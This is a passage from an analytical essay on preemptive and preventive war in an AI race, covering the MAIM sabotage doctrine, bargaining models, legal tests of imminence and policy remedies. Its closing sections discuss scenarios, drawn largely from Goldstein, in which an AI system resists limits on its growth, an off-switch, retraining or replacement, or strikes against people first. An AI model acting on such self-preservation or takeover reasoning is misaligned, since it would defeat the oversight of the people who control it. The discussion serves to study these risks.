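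The trigger also has to leave time for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja report David Abecassis's argument that a recursion might be over in days or weeks. They answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree to earlier limits if it proved faster. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then block the attack. If he is right, a rival that expected a very fast recursion would have to strike before it began, based on a forecast. If the process took years, the rival might have time to catch up or negotiate, and would have less need to strike.

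Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side would know whom to punish for an attack. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this would be true of attacks involving AI, because advanced systems could imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on punishment, because sabotage stops a project whether or not the victim finds out who was responsible.

That is a good answer for stopping the project, but they also want sabotage to work as a warning. They suggest that if talks fail, an early, limited attack can show a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack would be a poor warning, because the victim might mistake it for an equipment failure, or blame the wrong country and retaliate against it. A saboteur that claims responsibility avoids this confusion but invites retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review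 left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, so China could not assume that Washington would treat sabotage as minor.

Another criticism, made by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI programme as by having a rival wreck it. A threatened state may as well continue and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that pressure would still be useful. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it refused all demands for openness, its rivals would learn something about its intentions.

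Their better reply is that states should aim the threat at especially dangerous methods, such as recursion, and leave other AI development alone. A government could then avoid an attack and still keep most of its programme. This answers the objection about incentives only if the permitted methods are good enough to be worth keeping and the rival can observe the programme well enough to tell them from the forbidden ones.

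Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that their critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. Poor information, they say, could lead states to attack early even if no one had proposed a doctrine of sabotage. They are right that the motive doesn't depend on the doctrine, but a doctrine can also change behaviour. Mazarr thinks this one would make each side watch the other with something close to paranoia, ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. MAIM could ease or worsen tensions in the race, depending on whether states could agree on limits before they prepared to enforce them.

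### How long a lead would last

If a state does see its rival pulling ahead, how much it has to fear depends partly on how long it will stay behind. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. Their estimate compares companies' best models, and the gap between the two countries' armed forces could be larger or smaller.

Fearon's model of prevention can show why a short lead matters less than a lasting one. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning a war rose from 0.4 to 0.6 and stayed there, and B attacked because war was worth 5.00 to it and waiting was worth at most 3.70. Suppose instead that B eventually catches up and A's chance falls back to 0.4. While A is ahead, it takes all the benefits, and B accepts this because it expects better terms later. Each side would lose 1 by fighting.

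| How long A stays ahead | B's best total from waiting | B's total from attacking now |
|---|---|---|
| One period | 5.05 | 5.00 |
| Two periods | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Three periods | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| Permanently | 3.70 | 5.00 |

B waits only if A's lead lasts a single period and A lets B have everything in the period before. A short lead weakens the preventive motive but need not eliminate it. In the same model, a temporary leader may also be dangerous. If fighting cost A less than 0.5, A would do better to attack while still ahead than to let B catch up. Burdette and Demelash attribute this motive to a state with a monopoly on AGI.

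Technical leads also take time to become military ones, as Fearon points out. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If a new weapon takes three years to build, a rival that is six months behind in AI but can build weapons as quickly might get a similar one six months after the leader. The rival would then be in danger for those six months rather than permanently.

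A lead that is short in time can still be large in capability. If AI doubles in capability every year on some measure, a six-month lead makes the leader's systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time falls to a month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. A defender of MAIM made this argument in a reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article, and it is the best reason not to rely on the small gap of 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja also think a state that automated AI research first could leave the others far behind. The argument assumes that automating AI research speeds up progress that much, and that greater capability can quickly become military power. Even if the first assumption were true, the time needed to build and adopt new weapons would limit how quickly a state could turn capability into military power.

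Current Chinese views fit a weak motive for preventive war. According to Mazarr, most reports find that Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They think that applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and that China's open models give it lasting advantages even though they are less powerful. Mueller similarly suggests that Beijing may prefer to be a fast follower. However, a government might also express this view to discourage its rival from racing, and the view could change quickly if the gap widened.

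A small gap between the United States and China does not help a country that is far behind both. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading countries' systems. Russia could not expect to catch up on its own, so the lead it faced would be closer to the last row of the table than to the first. But Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, which would limit what either leading country could take from it.

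### Whether an attack would do more than delay

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim of an attack on an AI programme could rebuild its data centres, move training to other sites, or spread it across many. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Both claims can be true, because a company that loses one data centre can move its work to another, but may have nowhere to move it if it loses a large share of its chips and cannot buy more.

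How much a delay helps the attacker depends on how far ahead its rival is. An attacker that is six months behind and sets its rival back by nine ends up three months ahead, but the same attack makes little difference if the attacker is three years behind. A short lead therefore gives a state less reason to attack, but makes a successful attack more useful. The advantage may not last, because the victim can recover its position by sabotaging the attacker's programme in return. Mueller has suggested that a state losing the race might still accept this exchange.

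A trained AI model is a set of files, so its owner can keep copies in many places. An attack on the data centre that trained it might leave those copies intact, and would not erase what the owner had already learned. The attack could still deprive the owner of the computing power needed to run the model at scale. That would matter a great deal for an intelligence recursion, which depends on thousands of AI systems working at once, but much less if the model had already designed a new weapon.

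A state that is behind can also copy its rival's model instead of using force. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted one. The defender of MAIM who replied to them counted theft as a form of sabotage because it too narrows the gap between rivals. But theft weakens the preventive motive, because bombing the rival's laboratories would leave no new models to steal. Better security could therefore give the state that is behind more reason to attack those laboratories.

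Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the Gulf is weak evidence that force could stop an AI programme, because the data centres were outside the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. A government trying to halt either country's programme would have to hit many more sites inside a nuclear-armed country and then keep that country from recovering.

Doubts about stopping a rival have led some analysts to look for ways to live with its success. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course AI takes.

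### Racing and sabotage as games

Game-theoretic models can show how the incentives to race and to sabotage interact, though so far they leave out much of the uncertainty. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe two countries that simultaneously choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI. That country gains more, but the other still benefits from using the technology later. An AGI developed at the faster pace carries greater risks.

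To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose being first to develop AGI is worth 10 to a country and being second is worth 4. A country that accelerates alone has an 80 percent chance of being first. If both accelerate or neither does, each has a 50 percent chance. An AGI developed in haste does some expected harm to both countries. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| Expected harm from haste | Neither accelerates | Only this country does | Only the other does | Both do |
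|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 4 |

In the first row, each country does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so both accelerate and get 6 instead of a possible 7. In the second row, each would rather hold back if the other does, but would accelerate if it expected the other to. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that countries are more likely to race when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

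Neither country in this model can attack the other, but Root's work allows for sabotage. In his first game, a prisoner's dilemma, the United States and China each choose once whether to cooperate or sabotage the other. Cooperation would give them the most economic growth, but they end up sabotaging each other. He then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition more intense and less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps rivals cooperate by letting each punish the other for cheating.

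Root's first game looks like MAIM, but it ends differently. Under MAIM, states threaten sabotage to avoid having to carry it out. When the game is played only once, neither player can wait to see whether the other has held back, so a threat cannot change what either does. Deterrence requires at least two steps. One state decides whether to bid for dominance, and the other sees what it has done and responds. How well this works depends on how clearly the second state can see what the first is doing.

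Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and agree about the benefits of being first and the risks of haste. The resulting model is simple and useful for explaining why countries race. It is less useful for estimating the danger of preventive war because it leaves out doubt about a rival's programme, which Debs and Monteiro argue makes such a war possible.

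## Whether rapid change merges the two motives, and what law and policy make of the difference

A state that fears decline usually has years to arm, find allies or negotiate. If AI could shift the balance of power within weeks, the state's last chance to stop the shift might come only days before its rival was able to attack, and a single strike would serve both to stop the shift and to forestall the attack. Powell already treats preemption and prevention as one commitment problem. Rapid change adds a practical reason to treat them together, because leaders with a week to decide may not be able to say which motive they are acting on.

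### A month to decide

Suppose A and B are both nuclear powers, and B learns that A's AI project will probably give A the ability to destroy all of B's nuclear weapons in a month's time. A is not preparing to attack. B can bomb the data centres that the project depends on, but this will work only until the project is finished. (Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming strike dependable, but B has only to believe it.) The four questions that usually tell the motives apart give these answers:

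| Question | B's answer | Motive it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| What does B fear? | A new capability, which A might use or only threaten to use | Prevention |
| How soon? | In a month | Closer to preemption |
| What does waiting cost? | B would face any later war or negotiation without a deterrent | Prevention |
| Would B still strike if moving first gave no advantage? | Yes, so long as it expected the project to succeed | Prevention |

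Only the short deadline suggests preemption. If A halted the project and let B's inspectors confirm it, B would have no reason left to attack. But if A's missile crews were already preparing to launch, B would still have a reason to attack after the project stopped.

If the month passes and the project succeeds, B suddenly fears an attack by forces that already exist. In a crisis it might fire its missiles before A could destroy them, which would be preemption. A may have a preemptive motive even earlier, if it expects B to bomb the project and thinks it can destroy B's bombers first. Rapid change can therefore bring both motives into one crisis, but either different states have them or one state has them at different times.

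Speed does more harm by taking away the chance to wait and learn. In an earlier example, B saw an even chance that A would gain a decisive advantage and use it to destroy B. An attack had a 0.6 chance of ending that threat and a 0.2 chance of escalating to general war. Attacking was worth 0.64 to B, and never attacking 0.50. Now suppose that B's spies will find out for certain on day 20 whether the danger is real. If it isn't, B keeps the peace and gets 1. If it is, B attacks and can expect 0.48. Waiting for the spies is therefore worth 0.74, more than attacking at once. If they can't report until day 40, B has to choose without their report, and it attacks.

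A power shift that takes years leaves time for many such reports, some of which may show that the danger has passed. This is probably the best practical argument against preventive war, but it fails when the shift takes a month. The argument that the motives merge is right that B is then under the same pressure as a state that expects an attack, but B is still attacking to stop A from growing stronger.

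Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a faster race could be less dangerous if it is also more transparent. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure how far their rivals have got, and such a race could shorten that period and give both sides the same expectations. In the example, though, the report on day 20 prevents the attack, so the benefit comes from transparency, which speed makes harder to achieve. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. They also expect uncertainty about how large a lead is and how long it will last, which should make drastic action less tempting. If they are right, a state will seldom face anything like B's choice.

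### Where the law draws the line

According to RAND, international law generally accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but not a preventive one. The difference depends on whether the enemy's attack is imminent, and lawyers have argued about what "imminent" means since the nineteenth century.

In December 1837 British forces in Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been carrying men and supplies to rebels against British rule. Britain called this self-defence. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had done no more than that need required. Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it. Taken literally, Webster's words would rule out almost any planned attack,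 including Israel's in 1967, which followed three weeks of deliberation.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments read this to mean that a state must wait for the attack, so even preemption is illegal. Others, including the United States and Britain, argue that the inherent right is the one states had before 1945, and that it covers an attack that is about to happen.

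In September 2002 the Bush administration tried to broaden the idea of imminence. Its National Security Strategy argued that terrorists and rogue states could hide their weapons and use them without warning, so a defender might never see an army massing on its border. According to RAND, the document declared that the United States would not necessarily wait until an attack was imminent, though it did not suggest that the country would always strike first. The document called this preemption, but much of what it described was prevention in the older usage. RAND classifies the invasion of Iraq six months later as a classic preventive attack.

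After the invasion, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a High-level Panel to review how the UN dealt with threats, including when states may use force. The panel reported in 2004 that a state may act against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. A state that fears a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive action. The panel would not let states decide this for themselves, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". This rule is sensible for most of the world, but it offers little to a state that fears the United States or China, since either could veto any resolution against itself.

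Cyber operations are hard to fit into any test based on time, because an attack can take effect in less than a second and its preparation may be invisible. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by legal experts of how existing law applies to such operations, therefore focuses on the defender's last window of opportunity. Most of the experts would let a state act when the enemy has clearly committed itself to an armed attack and the state would otherwise lose its chance to defend itself effectively. If an enemy has planted destructive software in a power grid and decided to trigger it, the victim need not wait until the attack is about to begin, but the threat is not imminent if the enemy is only acquiring the ability to attack later.

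The one-month scenario shows how much depends on the choice of test.

| Standard | What it requires | Could B lawfully bomb A's project? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51, read literally | An armed attack has occurred | No |
| The *Caroline* test | An overwhelming need, with no alternative and no time to deliberate | No, because A is not about to attack |
| High-level Panel | An imminent attack, or approval by the Security Council | Only with the Council's approval |
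| 2002 National Security Strategy | A grave enough threat, even if nobody knows when the attack will come | Possibly, but this was one government's policy, not law |
| Last window of opportunity | A clear commitment to attack, and a last chance to stop it | Only if A has committed itself to attack |

In law, the last-window test comes closest to merging the two motives, because the deadline for acting depends on when the defender would lose the ability to respond, not on when the enemy would attack. B meets that part of the test. But B fails the requirement that the enemy be committed to attacking, because it knows what A will be able to do but not what A has decided to do. Dropping that requirement would allow preventive war whenever power shifted fast enough.

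### Certainty instead of nearness

In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, the philosopher Ezekiel Vergara proposes calling an attack preemptive if the threat is highly certain and preventive if it isn't. He rejects the time-based distinction used by writers on the ethics of war such as Michael Walzer and Jeff McMahan, who call an attack preemptive if the threat is imminent and preventive if it is more distant.

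Vergara argues from two invented cases. In one, a state learns that there is a 5 percent chance that its neighbour will attack in three days. In the other, the chance is 95 percent, but the attack would come in ten years. In both, the state can repel the attack only by striking immediately. Vergara thinks most people would find a strike wrong in the first case and reasonable in the second, though a test of imminence gives the opposite answers. He suspects that other writers share what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the bias towards the near, the habit of caring less about something merely because it is further off. Near threats are usually more certain than distant ones, so nearness is often a fair substitute for certainty, but in these cases the nearer attack is the less likely one.

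Vergara still condemns preventive war, as he defines it. He argues that a state that attacks on a 10 percent chance of a future invasion harms a neighbour that has done nothing wrong yet, and that it acts recklessly, like a drunk driver. He compares a man who buys a knife with one who grabs a knife while shouting threats. Few people who buy knives attack anybody. By the same reasoning, a large data centre is weak evidence that its owner means to attack, because most owners want one for other purposes.

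The obvious objection is that nobody can be 95 percent sure of what a government will do in ten years. Vergara replies that this is a practical difficulty, and that judging whether an attack is imminent can be just as hard. But predicting an attack ten years away is much harder than predicting one three days away. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that a change of leader, an economic crisis or a new alliance will remove the threat, an attack that now seems certain to come in ten years has only a 60 percent chance of happening. For the attack to be 95 percent likely, that yearly chance would have to be about half a percent. American officials who wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the early 1950s would have had to rule out changes such as Stalin's death.

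Vergara's cases also depend on the state having to strike now or lose its chance, a condition he says little about. If the threatened state in the second case could wait nine years and still defend itself, few people would let it attack today. The cases therefore support a test that requires both certainty and a last chance, which is close to what the Tallinn experts propose. Vergara improves on their proposal mainly by showing that a last chance does not excuse an attack on weak evidence.

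Certainty is a better test of whether a war is justified than of why it started. Classifying wars by certainty would make a war against a distant but likely attacker preemptive, even though the state that started it wanted to fight sooner rather than later. It would also leave out the declining state in Fearon's model, which goes to war because it expects worse terms and never expects an attack. B, with its even chance of disaster, falls between Vergara's two cases, and he does not say how much certainty is enough.

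### Who gets to call an attack preemptive

Because the law permits preemption more readily than prevention, a government attacking for preventive reasons has an incentive to call its attack preemptive. When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and missile forces on June 13, 2025, its government called the strikes preemptive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within months or a year. Even if he was right, the motive he described was preventive, because Israel was trying to stop a future weapon, as it had at Osirak. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic argued that there was no good evidence that Iran had decided to attack Israel with a weapon it did not yet have, and that the strikes were therefore almost certainly illegal. Others argued that Israel and Iran had already been at war since their exchanges of missiles in 2024. If so, Israel did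 not need to show that a new attack was imminent, and the difference between the two motives would not matter legally.

The United States joined in by bombing Iran's enrichment plants. Patell and Guest note that it justified this partly as helping to defend another country. They point out that a government with a large lead in AI could justify attacking a rival in the same way.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, Israel's defence minister again called the attack preemptive, and President Trump cited imminent threats. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a more unusual reason. He said the United States knew Israel was going to attack and expected Iran to respond by hitting American forces, so it struck first to reduce its losses. If that was the real motive, it was preemptive in the strict sense. But Iran's expected attack would have been a response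 to Israel's. If that were enough for self-defence, any two allies could make a preventive war legal by having one start it. Many international lawyers rejected the American case.

The same confusion surrounds possible attacks on AI projects. Jacob Stokes's study for the Center for a New American Security considers military strikes on Chinese data centres but does not recommend them. In September 2026 an editorial in the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, accused the study of floating a "preemptive strike" and called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". A strike to keep China from reaching AGI would normally be preventive. Although the editorial condemned the idea, it used the label that would make such a strike easier to defend.

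The Global Times's complaint about civilian infrastructure raises a separate legal question. Even in a lawful war, a state may attack only military objectives, and a data centre that serves banks and hospitals does not become one merely because it might train a dangerous model. The newspaper also warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers or power grids could be called a strategic threat. That warning is exaggerated, but it is fair to ask what would be safe from attack under such a rule.

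American writers do not agree on the labels either. Hendrycks and colleagues call the sabotage in their MAIM plan "preventive". Mazarr, who opposes the plan in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, describes it as a relentless danger of "preemptive" action. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid to dominate others through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and that critics who call sabotage coercive mistake self-defence for aggression. If governments accepted this argument, a preventive attack would count as a response to an attack already under way. None of the legal tests above supports the argument, because training a model is not an armed attack and need not show any commitment to launch one. The principle would also be dangerous for two countries that each suspect the other of seeking dominance.

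### Choosing remedies

Policymakers need to know which motive is at work because the remedies differ. Protecting forces and slowing decisions mainly reduce the motive to preempt, while a state that fears decline needs limits on its rival's gains or reassurance about how the rival will use them. The remedies overlap when the state fears that its rival will gain the ability to disarm it. If B can hide its missiles well enough that A's project would no longer disarm it, B has less reason to bomb the project. Hiding missiles would help much less if B mainly feared that A's economy would grow ten times larger.

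In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways of averting a preventive attack on an AI programme into three strategies. The first, "protect and preempt", makes an attack less likely to succeed. A state can harden its data centres, hide them, defend them, or build spare capacity so that no single loss matters. It pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can still choose whichever weak point is left. Protection also deters only if attacking has a downside for the attacker, so a hacker who risks almost nothing may try even when the chance of success is tiny. Mueller's "preempt" covers attacks on the enemy's means of attack, sometimes before the enemy has finished developing them, so the strategy can itself include preventive war.

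The second strategy, "threaten and respond", relies on retaliation. Mueller thinks it may be cheaper than protection, because the United States already pays for armed forces designed to fight China. But the threat has to be believable, and the victim has to know who attacked it. A precise red line makes a threat more credible but shows the other side how far it can safely go.

The third, "reassure and reward", makes peace more attractive. Mueller counts this as part of deterrence because a state may start a disastrous war if the alternative looks worse, and he uses Japan in 1941 as his example. He advises making rewards continuous and conditional on good behaviour, since a state that has received everything in advance can break its promise without losing anything. He also warns that reputations change slowly, and that a rival will believe actions over words when they conflict.

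No country could follow just one of these strategies, and they conflict with each other. A state can't fully protect its AI industry and also leave it vulnerable to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may ease a rival's suspicion but also makes the rival better able to attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that help one strategy without harming the others. The clearest example is the ability to trace a secret attack to its source, which makes retaliation more credible and threatens only attackers.

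### Riding out a rival's success

*The AGI Rideout Strategy*, by Frelinger and Mueller, proposes a strategy based mainly on protecting the American AI industry and countering a rival's AI-enabled forces. Frelinger and Mueller warn that the United States would be in serious danger from an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They model their strategy on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and do not intend it to win the race or slow it down.

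This would affect the calculation for B in two ways. If the United States could withstand a rival's AI-enabled forces, it would have less to fear from falling behind, and so less reason to attack. If its own AI industry could survive an attack, the rival would have less to gain from one. The strategy does less to ease a rival's fear of what the United States might do with AGI. A country that is good at surviving attacks and keeps racing may look more threatening, because it could act aggressively with less to lose.

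In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM in which the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, while both protect their industries and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace came from each side's inability to launch a successful first strike, while MAIM requires both sides to remain able to launch one. This criticism is right about the weapons that would be used to strike, but the two plans also rest on different views of the danger. Mazarr expects AI to advance through many uneven steps, and his plan would be much less reassuring if a rival were a month from being able to disarm the other side.

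### Proving restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not destroy them even if it could. Their answer relies on costly signals, actions that a state with bad intentions would be less willing to take. They find that many ordinary signals fail in this setting.

Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 4 to a restrained government, which would grow rich in peace, and 10 to an aggressive one, which would use the peace to achieve dominance. If the gesture needed to reassure a rival costs 3, either type of government will pay for it, so the rival learns nothing. If it costs 5, only the aggressive type will pay. A government therefore cannot prove its restraint by spending money that is gone whatever happens later. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about costs that a state pays in instalments.

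A deposit that the government loses only if it breaks its promise works better. In this example, the aggressive government values dominance at 6 more than peaceful growth, so it would keep its promise if the deposit were worth more than 6. Patell and Guest suggest the United States could keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But a sum that is enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and a dominant state might take its deposit back.

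Patell and Guest also describe "active shields", weapons that physically cannot fire except in response to an attack. A force of such weapons would reduce both motives for striking first, because it could neither launch a surprise attack in a crisis nor conquer a weaker rival later. Engineers would have to build sensors that could not mistake something else for an attack, and rivals would need a way to verify the limits. Patell and Guest admit that this is far outside current policy.

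Some smaller steps could be taken sooner. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, though users can often get models to break such rules. Congress could also demand more say over attacks. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who starts hostilities must report them within 48 hours and end them within 60 days unless Congress approves, but past administrations have argued that some air strikes were too limited to count as hostilities. Patell and Guest point out that a bill proposed in 2014 to replace the resolution would have covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and was expected to last, or did last, more than a week. An automated first strike might involve no soldiers and end within an hour, so the bill might not have covered it.

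Even these steps could backfire. New rules for weapons designed by AI are meant to prevent an attack, but a rival might take them as a sign that such weapons are close and attack sooner. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk. They doubt that any single measure would be enough, and suggest combining several.

### Measures that help with one danger and worsen the other

Limits on sudden gains would address the preventive motive more directly than promises, but someone has to verify compliance. Vaynman and Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that military and civilian AI look so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems look different, for example by running them on separate hardware, rather than agree to limit AI itself. Rockets provide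 a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed missiles and space launchers in much the same way, but by the 1970s they kept missiles in hardened silos and launched satellites from open pads, so outsiders could easily tell the two apart. If outsiders could also tell military data centres from commercial ones, a rival would have less reason to fear the commercial ones.

Other measures involve a choice between the two dangers.

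| Measure | Effect on preemption | Effect on prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Require human review of warnings before any response | Reduces mistaken attacks | Little |
| Leave data centres open to attack | May tempt a rival to hit them first in a crisis | Reassures a rival that it could still stop a dangerous project |
| Share AI technology with a rival | May improve its ability to attack | Narrows the gap that it fears |
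| Spy on a rival's AI laboratories | The victim may take the intrusion for the start of an attack | Gives warning, and may show that the danger is smaller than it seemed |
| Disperse or hide data centres | Reduces the owner's fear of losing them to a surprise attack | Makes an attack less useful afterwards, but creates a deadline before the work is finished |

B's decision can depend heavily on timing when A disperses its data centres. Before the move, an attack by B has a 0.6 chance of ending the threat. Once the data centres are spread across many protected sites, that chance falls to 0.2. Attacking is then worth 0.48 to B and waiting 0.50, so B keeps the peace. While the move is under way, B can still get 0.64 by attacking. It could instead wait for its spies to report on day 20, but waiting is better only if an attack would then still have at least a 0.35 chance of success. If the move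 will be nearly complete by then, B attacks now.

The solution is for A to disperse its data centres early. When B saw only a one-in-eight chance that A would destroy it, attacking was worth 0.76 to B and waiting 0.88, so A could have moved them then without provoking an attack. A would also do better to scatter them openly than to hide them. Scattered sites are hard to destroy even if a rival can see them, but hiding them leaves the rival unsure what else is hidden, and in Debs and Monteiro's theory that kind of doubt leads to preventive war.

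## Whether the distinction holds when the parties are AI systems

Fearon's and Powell's conditions don't require the two sides to be states. Each side needs some chance of winning a fight, something to lose by fighting, and the ability to make and break promises. An AI system could have all of these. It might act for a government, as a general or an ambassador does, or it might pursue its own goals that conflict with what people want. When it acts for a government, the reasons for a first strike are still the government's, and the AI mainly affects how credible each side is. When it pursues its own goals, the reasons are the AI's, and software differs from a state in ways that affect both the preemptive and the preventive motive.

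### AI agents acting for governments

Suppose A and B each put an AI agent in charge of negotiating over the province and of using force if the talks fail. The odds and costs of war are the same as before, so a large first-strike advantage or power shift would still rule out a deal. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, sets out a research programme on how to avoid conflict between transformative AI systems, meaning systems that change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

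Clifton treats prevention much as Fearon does, so his argument depends on the rising side being unable to bind itself to a deal. As part of his programme, he examines whether AI systems could make commitments that people cannot.

One possible method comes from a branch of game theory in which each player is a computer program that can read the other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that such programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if they play it only once. Each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Neither owner gains by submitting a different program, because the other program would then defect.

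Fearon's gunslingers could similarly turn their backs safely if each carried a gun that would not fire while the other's gun ran the same software. This would be harder for two governments, because B would have to know that the code A showed it was the code controlling A's missiles, and that A had no other missiles. The most capable AI systems are also neural networks, and nobody can reliably predict what a neural network will do by reading the billions of numbers that make it up. B could therefore confirm that both sides were running the same files and still not know how those files would behave in a crisis.

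A commitment of this kind has to last only a few days to get two states through a crisis, but to avert a preventive war it has to last as long as the rising state stays strong. In Fearon's example, the rising state, A, could have kept the peace by binding itself to take only 45 percent of the benefits forever. An AI agent could make that promise for A, but A's government could replace the agent once A had grown stronger. AI agents are therefore more promising as a way to avert preemptive wars than preventive ones.

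A greater ability to make binding commitments could also cause wars. An agent that can bind itself to a fair division can just as easily bind itself to attack unless it gets nine tenths of the province. If both agents commit to that demand before either learns of the other's commitment, they will fight a war that neither government wanted, even if there is no first-strike advantage or shift in power.

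### An AI system in conflict with people

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies Fearon's bargaining model to a conflict between people and AGI, which he defines as AI that can replace human labour across much of the economy. He considers only AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, that can reason about what an opponent will do, and that are about as powerful as people. He writes that the model would not apply to a vastly stronger AI, just as it does not apply to people who step on anthills.

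Some people expect AI systems to prefer compromise to war. A commenter on *The Argument for Near Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks this makes sense if, as many social scientists believe, war usually leaves the parties worse off than a settlement would. Goldstein agrees that this is why most conflicts end without violence. But he argues that the harms of war deter the two sides from fighting only if they roughly agree on who would win and can trust each other to keep a deal. He expects neither condition to hold between people and AI.

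People and an AI might disagree about who would win a war because AI abilities are hard to measure, the two sides have never fought, and many people may refuse to believe that software could beat them. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, and the winner would take the rest. People give the AI a 10 percent chance of winning, and the AI gives itself 60 percent. People then expect to get 0.72 of what is in dispute and the AI expects 0.48, which adds up to 1.2, so no peaceful division satisfies both. The same is true of any disagreement of more than 25 percentage points in which each side rates its own chances higher than the other does. This would be a war of miscalculation, which requires neither a preemptive nor a preventive motive.

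Goldstein's argument about power shifts involves both motives. He expects AI systems to keep getting stronger, so people are the declining side and have a preventive motive to attack while they still can. The AI may foresee this and attack first. Its motive is preemptive if it expects people to attack soon. The argument depends on the AI's power growing a great deal whatever people do, and probably in large steps. Goldstein expects this because AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves.

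The evidence for sudden gains is weaker than the evidence for steady ones. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score the tests. A model that gradually gets more digits of a sum right seems to improve suddenly if the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. Goldstein points out that nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war, a doubt that also applies to his own evidence. A smooth rise in scores might still produce a sudden rise in military power if, for example, an AI became just good enough to break into the systems that control it.

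Because people own the data centres and make the chips, they can also slow the AI's growth without fighting it, which a declining state usually can't do to its rival. Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI abilities grow and how far AI systems may improve other AI systems. In Powell's terms, these limits keep each shift in power smaller than what both sides save by avoiding war. They would work only while people still controlled the hardware and could agree to hold back, and companies and governments in a race might not agree.

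The AI might object to the limits on its growth because they take away power it would otherwise have, and an off-switch takes away even more. Goldstein compares bargaining over either one to bargaining over strategic territory, where whoever gets the territory becomes stronger, as Stalin would have with the Finnish islands. He sees no obvious compromise. His view is more convincing for the off-switch, which either works or doesn't, than for self-improvement. People could allow a little improvement at a time and check the results, which is how Powell thinks states can settle such disputes.

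Goldstein treats AI as the rising side, but a particular AI system may be the declining one. Developers regularly replace their models, and they may retrain a model to change its goals. An AI that expected to lose everything next month would be like a state whose rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. It would attack if it expected any net gain from trying, however small its chance of success. The motive would be preventive, and the remedy would be to give the AI something to lose. For example, a developer might promise to keep a retired model's files or to let it pursue some harmless part of its goals.

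### Off-switches and surviving copies

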